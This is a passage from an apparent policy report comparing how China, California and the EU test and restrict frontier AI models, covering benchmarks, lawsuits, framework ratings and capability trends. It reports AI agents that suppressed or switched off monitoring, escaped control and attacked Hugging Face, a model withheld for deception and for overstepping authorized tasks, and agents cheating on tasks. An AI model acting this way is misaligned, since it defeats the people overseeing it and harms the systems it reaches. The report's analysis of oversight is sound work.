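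Outsiders can still question a finished model. In 2025, China Media Project asked models from Zhipu AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Alibaba's model named some, but the other two gave only a template answer about the government's work for ethnic cultures. A few questions like this can reveal a lot about political filtering, but testing whether a model will help with weapons takes specialists.

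### Benchmarks from CAICT and the MIIT

CAICT, the MIIT's think tank, has tested models for one catastrophic danger, writing attack code. In November 2025 it published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, according to a summary by AI Safety in China. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". When people without expertise asked for attack code in ordinary language, they got working code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. When requests were disguised in more advanced ways, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time.

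These results are more informative about cyberattacks than any score under GB/T 45654. But a high-risk rating from CAICT has no legal consequence of its own, and the models were open-source, so users could already download them. CAICT has also usually published its results without naming individual models, which spares the companies embarrassment but removes much of the pressure on them to improve.

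CAICT's 2026 benchmark includes loss of control and dangerous misuse, but the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new categories. According to AI Safety in China, the first results were for agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many couldn't reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

The MIIT is also building a benchmark through another of its institutes, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the institute published a call on July 13 for companies and experts to help, with applications due the next day. The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine automated stress tests with human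 oversight and include attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

The institute plans to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654, so it probably took its list from the standard. If it did, biological weapons will be missing again. A common benchmark would still be better than questions that each provider writes for itself, but companies that help build the test will know it well and could train their models to pass it.

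### Chinese penalties after launch

Chinese regulators also act against services that are already running, often in campaigns. In April 2025, the CAC began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. In June it announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, and removed more than 960,000 pieces of content. Its targets included services that had not completed the required filing, apps that "undress" people in photographs, cloned faces and voices, and missing labels.

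Regulators have penalized individual providers on similar grounds. In 2024, a district office of the CAC in Chongqing warned the operator of an AI writing website for generating prohibited content and temporarily suspended the site's writing function. Under the Interim Measures, regulators can warn a provider, order it to correct a problem, and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

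None of these grounds concerned catastrophic risk. The campaign could act against a dangerous model if its developer had failed to file it, but the offense would be the failure to file. A developer that hid a worrying result from a weapons test would be hard to punish under the Interim Measures, because they did not require the test.

### What Western developers show outsiders

Western developers usually publish a system card with each major model. Anyone can compare the card with the company's framework and look for omissions. But the developer writes the card and decides what to include.

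Even independent reports depend heavily on developers' own figures. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers who get ten tries can get around a model's safeguards about half the time with prompt injection (inputs written to circumvent them), but the developers had reported these success rates themselves.

Outside evaluators such as METR provide a partial check on compliance. They can publicly disagree with a developer, as METR did when it found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold. But they need the developer's permission to see unpublished evidence, and they can't stop a release.

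Government institutes, such as UK AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are more independent because they don't sell models, but SB 53 gives neither of them a role in deciding whether a company may launch one. The EU's AI Office is the main exception in the West, since it can now evaluate a model itself and restrict it.

Much of the everyday checking inside companies is automated. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Any test, Chinese or Western, is less useful if the model behaves differently when it is being tested.

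### GPT-6.1 Astra and a resignation

A developer's own tests can still stop a release. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

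No American law required this decision, and neither did the capability thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework, none of which covered deception. The tests in GB/T 45654 would probably have missed the problem because they measure a chatbot's answers, not whether an agent stays within its instructions.

However, only OpenAI could make the decision, because nobody outside the company had seen the results and so nobody else could object to them. The company was also under unusual pressure. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August, and served a subpoena the day after the Reuters story, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A company not under investigation might have released the model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2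 Astra, in November.

Digital Market Reports wrote in October that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early that month and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports OpenAI's reply, at least for one model. Robinson's criticism doesn't show that the company broke a particular promise, but Robinson knew far better than most outsiders how the company produced its published evidence. SB 53's whistleblower protections probably wouldn't have helped much here, because a complaint about culture isn't a report of a specific danger or a violation of the law.

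### Alleged breaches of SB 53

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent allegation of an SB 53 violation in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was the first OpenAI rated "High" for cyberattacks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that OpenAI's framework called for safeguards at this level to stop a misaligned model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the launch.

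OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on tests and the judgment of internal experts, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous.

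OpenAI's interpretation may be what its staff originally meant. But the company explained it in the safety report released with the model instead of amending the framework first. The Midas Project's complaint about the timing is therefore hard to answer, whichever reading is correct. SB 53 makes amendments so easy that a company has little excuse for leaving an ambiguity in place until it releases a model.

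The second, simpler dispute concerns OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, which promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview released in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year.

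OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its work on the most serious risks, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. It had tested the models under the older framework, under which Astra received its "Critical" rating for cyberattacks.

This reply works better for cyberattacks than for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess as a separate category. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, though an outsider can't tell whether it did. In that case, it may have followed its framework, and the dispute would be about whether its published summaries were complete enough for SB 53.

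Whether Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats or OpenAI's partial halt in August broke SB 53 depends on how a court would read each company's framework.

In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating OpenAI under SB 53. The state sued the company in November, but under other laws.

### California's lawsuit over Hugging Face

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days in July. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring, failed to follow its own internal policies, and missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped.

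The legal claims concern unfair competition and public nuisance, a doctrine that lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community. In *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vinyas (2026) summarizes the complaint and lists no claim under SB 53, although the law addresses loss of control and the case concerns a real instance of it. The likely reason is the law's narrow definition of an incident. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake.

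The investigation produced new evidence. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also describes an attack in which agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's critical systems. But the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If this is true, even a prosecutor with subpoena power had trouble finding out what happened.

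OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, and to its new framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The reports count in OpenAI's favor, but they are a weak answer to the complaint about the subpoenas, because OpenAI chose what went into them.

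Eight state attorneys general also announced coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These suits are largely about harm to ChatGPT's users, including children. They and similar suits by Florida and Texas mostly cite the escaped agents as something OpenAI hid from its customers. Vinyas notes that the remedies these states want range from disclosing incidents to halting work on new models until third parties have verified the safeguards.

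In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law that Bonta used. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports of an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits want a court to block further development of the most advanced models.

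A US court order that stopped a developer until outsiders had checked its safeguards would be stricter than China's filing, because it would also cover training and internal tests. But lawsuits are slow, and Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, doubted that California's case would move fast enough to have any effect unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case is pending.

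### Comparing the checks

| | China's filing | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of the tester | Provider or an assessor it pays, then the CAC | Developer, with outside evaluators mostly by invitation | Developer, but the AI Office can run or commission its own tests |
| Publicity of results | Names of accepted services, without scores | Frameworks and summaries of risk assessments, but not the reports on internal use | Detailed reports go to the AI Office |
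| Power to block | CAC can refuse or suspend a public service | None in SB 53; a court can issue an order under other laws | AI Office can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Main sanction | Loss of access to the public market | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

Testing for ordinary content is more independent in China than in California, because a public official repeats the test. The difference mostly disappears for biological weapons and loss of control, because no published Chinese rule requires the CAC to test for these dangers, and in California the developer tests for them itself. METR's reviews probably come closest to an independent check on such risks in the United States.

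California's system is far more public than China's. The Midas Project found the missing risk tiers by comparing two sets of public documents, which nobody could do with a Chinese filing. But an outsider can spot a missing test more easily than a badly run one. Singer and colleagues conclude that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

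China has the strongest routine power to block a launch, but that power doesn't apply to models a company is still testing. The EU's AI Office can act against a model without a filing, though its powers are only a few months old.

The penalties under SB 53 are small for companies of this size. A developer just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold takes in about $19 million in two weeks. If a two-week delay cost it even a tenth of that, it would lose more than the maximum penalty for one violation. The penalty under the unfair competition law is even lower, at $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. It would be much higher if the court counted every misled customer. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up the profits from its allegedly unsafe practices, which could cost it far more than the fines.

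A refused filing can hurt a Chinese company more than any of these fines, because the company cannot offer the service to the public in China. But it can apply again, so what it loses is usually time.

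## What has been measured about developers and their models

The best company safety framework scores 34 percent in a rating by SaferAI, a research organization that compares AI companies' risk management with that of industries like aviation. The median score is 18 percent. The rating includes no Chinese companies because none had published a framework. Tests of the models themselves cover both countries, but they mostly measure capability, and only a few compare safeguards.

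### Ratings of company frameworks

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic scored highest, averaging 34 percent, with 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent on the four groups. OpenAI came second with 33 percent, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting practices already in use elsewhere.

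Some of the lowest scores concern catastrophic risk directly. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Almost none described how it would find dangers not already on its list. For loss of control, companies typically offered research directions instead of the safeguards the raters wanted.

The researchers rated only the text of each framework, so a low score does not prove that a company behaves badly. A company may do more or less than it writes down. For example, xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. It had also removed specific thresholds from its draft framework before finalizing it, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The researchers checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good, so a company could score well with thresholds that are far too high.

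SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent. Anthropic's score is out of date because it is based on the May 2025 version of its framework, which was written before the company dropped its general promise to pause.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses practice as well as documents and includes three Chinese companies. Seven experts, among them Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence from before June 3, 2026. The table shows three of the domains next to SaferAI's scores.

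| Developer | SaferAI, 2025 | Index, overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- |
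| xAI | 16% | F (0.65) | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | No framework | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba received a D- for safety frameworks, although neither had published one. The Index attributes their ratings largely to the Chinese regulatory environment, so the reviewers apparently gave the companies some credit for rules that the state imposes on them. The reviewers criticized relying on those rules alone as "complete passivity" in a strategy for highly advanced AI.

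The two companies did best on current harms, where they finished ahead of Meta and xAI. That domain includes benchmarks of ordinary safety, privacy and watermarking, which are close to Chinese regulators' concerns. DeepSeek works under the same filing system and received a D-, so the system alone is unlikely to explain the two companies' results.

The reviewers found that four leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the report as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. But the Index also notes that these four companies and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. That timing is some of the better evidence that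 the new laws affect what companies do. The laws require a company to have a framework but let it drop a promise to pause, which is consistent with both findings.

The grades need some caution because the institute campaigns on AI risk and its reviewers chose their own weights. The institute also keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a developer that tests carefully but publishes little will do badly. One of the ten is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Five of the nine companies did, including Z.ai but neither of the other Chinese companies.

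### Counting frameworks and published tests

Zhang and colleagues found that eight of the twenty Seoul signatories, including all three from China, had not published a framework. SaferAI names six of the eight: Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI, Mistral, the American company Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, but called compliance patchy worldwide.

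By June 2026, little had changed at the two of these companies that the Index covers. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had not published a framework, and the reviewers told Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it must give the AI Office a framework, but outsiders may never see the whole document. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so a count of broken commitments leaves out two of China's most important developers.

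The count of Western developers with a framework is also no longer much evidence of goodwill, because SB 53 has required large developers to publish one since January 2026.

Zhang and colleagues also report that three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. The number is probably higher now. Z.ai published its model's scores on two hacking benchmarks in August 2026, and Moonshot did something similar in October. If neither was among the original three, the count is at least five. But a hacking benchmark score is only part of a risk evaluation, which also has to establish what score would be too dangerous and whether the safeguards work.

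The count excludes unpublished tests. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without disclosing the results. This is better than not testing, but nobody outside the company can use the results.

### Concordia's Risk Monitor

Concordia AI built a platform to track the risks of models from different countries over time. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the first edition, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and monitored cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The platform was the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

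The edition for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In July 2026, Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform and reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

The first of these findings makes sense, because a developer can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens and quickly check whether it does. Training a model not to deceive its overseers is much harder, since a model that is good at deception may also pass the test. The July increase is harder to interpret because it coincided with a new version of the platform. Some of it may come from changes in the tests, and some from models becoming more capable without their safeguards getting worse.

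CAICT tested a narrower sample of fifteen coding models, all Chinese, so its results cannot show whether Chinese models help amateurs write attack code more readily than American ones do. According to Zhang and colleagues, the same CAICT report discusses risk assessment frameworks from the EU, Britain and major AI developers, so CAICT's staff presumably know how to run a wider comparison.

### Official tests of Chinese models

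The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has evaluated Chinese models since at least 2025. In November of that year, CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in overall ability. GLM-5.2 was similar in hacking ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old. CAISI called the model's performance on safeguards and security mixed.

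A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), four days before the planned release of the weights. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that on one set of 41 tasks, the leading American models achieved a full exploit in 20, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 achieved none.

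The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that the model's safeguards failed to block offensive operations.

These results do not clearly favor either country's approach. The American models had more dangerous abilities, but their developers kept them on their own servers. Kimi K3 had weaker abilities, but its safeguards were ineffective and anyone would soon be able to download it. Whether the American models or Kimi K3 add more to the risk of a catastrophe depends on how well the American safeguards work.

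### The same tests of safeguards

The clearest comparison of American and Chinese safeguards comes from an interested party, Anthropic. Its simple attacks usually worked on GLM-5.3 but failed against protected Claude models. The gap is probably too large for bias alone to explain. But Anthropic compared a model with public weights to a service it can add filters to, so the gap may be due more to open weights than to differences between the countries.

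Independent testers have found large differences among American models too. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a test of four models under identical conditions. The testers broke the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at little cost, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The security company Gray Swan runs the same private tests on each new model. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 54 models, gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with a biological weapon succeeds. The chance is 2.9 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At 2.9 percent per attempt, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 77 percent chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer notices the attempts and closes the account.

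The closest thing to a common measure of loss of control is Gray Swan's test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8 percent, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Google develops both Gemini models under the same framework and laws, yet Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon. Cheating on a task is also very different from escaping human control, so the test covers only a small part of the risk.

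Concordia's platform covers loss of control for both countries' models, but its main finding of stagnation is a general trend and does not rank Chinese models against Western ones. The evidence so far does not yet support the conclusion that either country's models are easier to control.

### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material

In October 2026 Moonshot went further than adding filters and removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent as a result, doubling the number of tasks it failed. But its predecessor, which worried British and American evaluators in July, had scored only 33 percent, so by this measure the new model is still far better at hacking.

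Removing material from training is a sensible method for an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that filtering harmful topics out of training data prevents misuse more robustly than "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Other researchers have reversed unlearning by training a model on fewer than 100 examples. But filtering is less suited to hacking than to biological weapons, because attackers and good programmers need many of the same skills. Moonshot wanted to sell a strong coding model, which probably limited how much material it could remove.

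No published Chinese rule seems to have required the removal. GB/T 45654 includes no test of hacking ability, and the filing procedure does not clearly apply to the publication of weights. The closest is the export control proposal of October 16, which would prohibit the export of some technology for generating malicious code. Moonshot announced its curbs only eight days later, and it must have chosen its training data before that. The proposal was also not yet in force, and the temporary rule in force at the time required registration but did not limit what a model can do.

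Officials may have privately asked Moonshot for the change, because they had been discussing foreign access to advanced models with several Chinese companies since July. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) presents it as the company's own announcement amid growing fear of autonomous hacking. *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (China Daily, 2026) describes Moonshot as "deliberately limiting" the model. The public assessment of Kimi K3 may also have contributed, because few companies would want a second report that their safeguards did not work.

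So a Chinese developer went beyond the state's rules, much as Z.ai had when it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. Two cases cannot establish a trend, but they weaken the claim that Chinese companies do only what regulators tell them to do.

### Why the figures cannot settle the question

The Index does not settle which of the two approaches is better. The five American companies average 1.78 points and the three Chinese companies 0.74, but the American scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread about twice the gap between the averages. Mistral, which is subject to the strictest Western law, came last.

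Nine companies is also a very small sample. The three Chinese companies finished fifth, sixth and eighth, which adds up to 19. If the nine places were assigned at random, the places of any three given companies would add up to 19 or more about 19 percent of the time (in 16 of the 84 possible combinations).

More companies would not solve the main problem, which is that Chinese and American developers differ in many ways besides their rules:

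- **Capability:** A weaker model gets a lower score for dangerous abilities whatever its developer does about safety. Its developer also has less reason to pay for strong safeguards. UK AISI picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for its cyber tests because they were candidates for the most capable open-weight model, so even these results do not describe a typical Chinese model.
- **Open weights:** Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, which rules out many safeguards. American open-weight models have the same weakness. In Gray Swan's public competition of November 2026, the easiest of 24 models to break was Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.
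- **Budgets:** The largest American developers can pay for laboratory trials, outside testers and constant monitoring. A Chinese start-up with few chips might not be able to, even if the law told it to.
- **Publication habits:** American companies publish long system cards, partly because customers, journalists and now SB 53 expect them. Chinese companies submit their evidence to the CAC, where no rating organization can see it.

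The last difference biases the ratings toward companies that publish. Suppose two companies run the same test for biological weapons knowledge and add the same safeguards, but one publishes its report and the other sends it only to a regulator. The first will score higher on nearly every public rating, although the public is equally well protected from both models.

### A more informative comparison

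A better study would test one model under different rules. A Chinese company might offer the same model as a filed chatbot on the mainland, as a service for foreign customers, and as downloadable weights. Testers could ask all three the same questions about weapons. If the mainland chatbot refused far more often than the foreign service, the filing would be a likely cause, because the developer, its budget and the underlying model would be the same. Testing the downloaded version would show how much of the protection came from filters. Such a study would cost little, but it would measure only the effect on answers and miss what happens inside the company before launch.

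Measuring a new rule's effect requires test results from before and after it comes into force. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) shows how this could work for biology. SecureBio repeatedly runs 542 expert-written prompts on models from ten developers and measures how many hazardous requests each model refuses and how many harmless ones it answers. Most scores barely changed between early October and early November 2026. However, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 percent to 57 percent, and no new law explained the increase.

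Because of jumps like that, the study also needs a comparison group. Suppose TC260 adds biological weapons to its standard, and Chinese models then go from refusing 60 percent of hazardous prompts to 80 percent. If open-weight models of similar ability from Nvidia and Mistral went from 65 to 75 percent in the same months, about 10 of the 20 points would probably have come without the change to the standard, and the other 10 would be a fair estimate of its effect.

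Studying loss of control would require access to the developers. Evaluators would have to check, at matched companies in both countries, whether staff tested a model before using it internally, whether monitoring was switched on, and how long staff took to notice an agent that had broken its instructions. OpenAI has let outside evaluators do some of this work. A Chinese developer could invite the Shanghai AI Laboratory to do the same, and the two groups of evaluators could agree on the questions beforehand.

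## How the rules are revised, and under what pressure

Any study of a new rule's effect will soon be out of date, because developers keep releasing stronger models and rule-makers keep changing the rules. A Chinese national standard can take well over a year to take effect after a usable text exists. A company can rewrite its own safety framework in weeks, but it can weaken the framework just as fast. Competition pushes companies to do so, and the Chinese government faces some of the same pressure.

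### How long Chinese rules take

TC260 published the technical document behind GB/T 45654 in February 2024. The national standard came out in April 2025 and took effect that November, so it took about 20 months to turn the guidance into a standard in force. Providers could use the 2024 document in the meantime.

Binding rules can be issued faster than recommended ones. Angela Huyue Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the CAC published its draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. It finalized them as the Interim Measures within three months, and they took effect on August 15. The CAC could move this quickly partly because the Interim Measures are short and leave the tests for others to specify, and partly because it considered the subject urgent. Urgency seems to affect the speed of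 Chinese rule-making more than a document's legal rank does.

A new version of the AI Safety Governance Framework comes out every September. In version 3.0, TC260 makes "agile governance" one of its principles and describes oversight that runs alongside the technology and keeps improving. It also recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new products under supervision, with some room for mistakes. The framework is not binding, so companies have less reason to fight over its wording, which makes yearly updates easier to manage.

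TC260's practice guides are narrower and more practical than the framework. The committee released a draft guide to emergency response for generative AI in December 2024 and the final version on September 22, 2025. Between the two releases, according to Zhang and colleagues, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should set up systems for AI monitoring, early warning and emergency response. TC260 had begun work on the guide without waiting for that instruction.

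Under the emergency guide, providers should form response teams, hold drills, and monitor their models' inputs, outputs and parameters in real time. When something goes wrong, the provider classifies the incident, contains it (for example, by suspending the service or retraining the model), and reports significant cases to regulators. AI Safety in China gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the highest severity level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of the second highest.

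The guide covers content, data and cyberattacks. It briefly mentions models that share hacking techniques, but not loss of control or help with biological weapons. A provider whose agent had copied itself to a foreign server could learn from the guide whom to call, but would find little advice on how to deal with the agent. The reporting channels would still work for worse emergencies than those it covers, and TC260 could add new incident types without rebuilding the system.

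### The response to OpenClaw

The fastest Chinese response of 2026 concerned the open-source agent OpenClaw. AI Safety in China gives the sequence:

- **February 5:** The MIIT's vulnerability database warned of "relatively high security risks" in some versions.
- **Mid-March:** CNCERT, the national computer emergency response center, warned about malicious plugins, known flaws, misunderstood instructions, and commands hidden in web pages that could make the agent leak data.
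- **About a week later:** The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" (OpenClaw's mascot is a lobster), which warned that the agent could spread misinformation.
- **Spring:** TC260 released its draft practice guide on using the software safely.

The warnings reached a large audience. The ministry's manual passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times. CNCERT then issued separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. The AI Industry Alliance, the state-backed group behind the 2024 safety commitments, began testing the security of cloud platforms that offered the agent. Focusing on the platforms was sensible because a few cloud companies are much easier to reach than everyone who installs a free program.

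Chinese agencies could move this fast because OpenClaw is software, and they already had offices that warn the public about unsafe software. They did not have to agree on a new theory of AI risk first. But the warnings came after people had started using the agent, and they mostly explained how to configure it. That delay is tolerable when the risk is leaked data, but if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, even a good warning six weeks after its release might be worthless.

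### Revision times and METR's estimate

These intervals look long compared with how fast AI models are improving. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which METR published on November 20, 2026, estimates that models' "time horizons" on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

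At that rate, the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, growing about tenfold in 12 months and about 47-fold in 20.

| Interval | Approximate length | Growth in time horizon at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw: first warning to CNCERT's warning | 6 weeks | 1.3-fold |
| Interim Measures: draft to taking effect | 4 months | 2-fold |
| Emergency guide: draft to final version | 9 months | 6-fold |
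| Framework: one version to the next | 12 months | 10-fold |
| GB/T 45654: technical document to taking effect | 20 months | 47-fold |

These figures are for the same delays starting now, with the trend continuing. They probably overstate what happened while GB/T 45654 was being drafted, because progress was slower then. METR put the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026. That is a 27-fold increase in 20 months, or a doubling about every 4.2 months. The comparison is rough because METR has since moved to harder tasks.

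The calculation also does not mean that models become 47 times as dangerous in 20 months. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they are more relevant to cyberattacks and automated research than to growing a virus. A model that completes a task half the time may be too unreliable for a criminal who gets only one attempt.

Not all rules become outdated this quickly. A limit on the share of prejudiced answers, or a requirement to label AI-generated video, makes as much sense for a model that can work alone for a week as for one that can work alone for ten minutes.

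Rules that assume something about what a model can do become outdated fastest. Suppose TC260 writes a test for AI agents in which a supervisor has to notice mistakes during a one-hour task. Twenty months later, the agents on the market might be doing 47-hour tasks, and the test's scores would be weak evidence of whether anyone could supervise them.

Capability thresholds avoid part of this problem because they are written before any model has the ability they describe. But fast progress shortens the warning they give. If a developer sets a yellow line at a quarter of the time horizon that would cross a red line, the two are only two doublings, or 7.2 months, apart. TC260 needed nine months just to finalize its emergency guide. For 20 months' notice, the yellow line would have to be at about a forty-seventh of the red one, and many harmless models would cross it. It would be better to agree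 on the safeguards before any model reaches the yellow line than to draft them in the seven months that follow.

Companies can revise their frameworks more quickly than any of the Chinese bodies can revise theirs. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. But companies don't always revise quickly. The thresholds OpenAI applied to Astra in September 2026 were 17 months old.

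### Postponement in the EU

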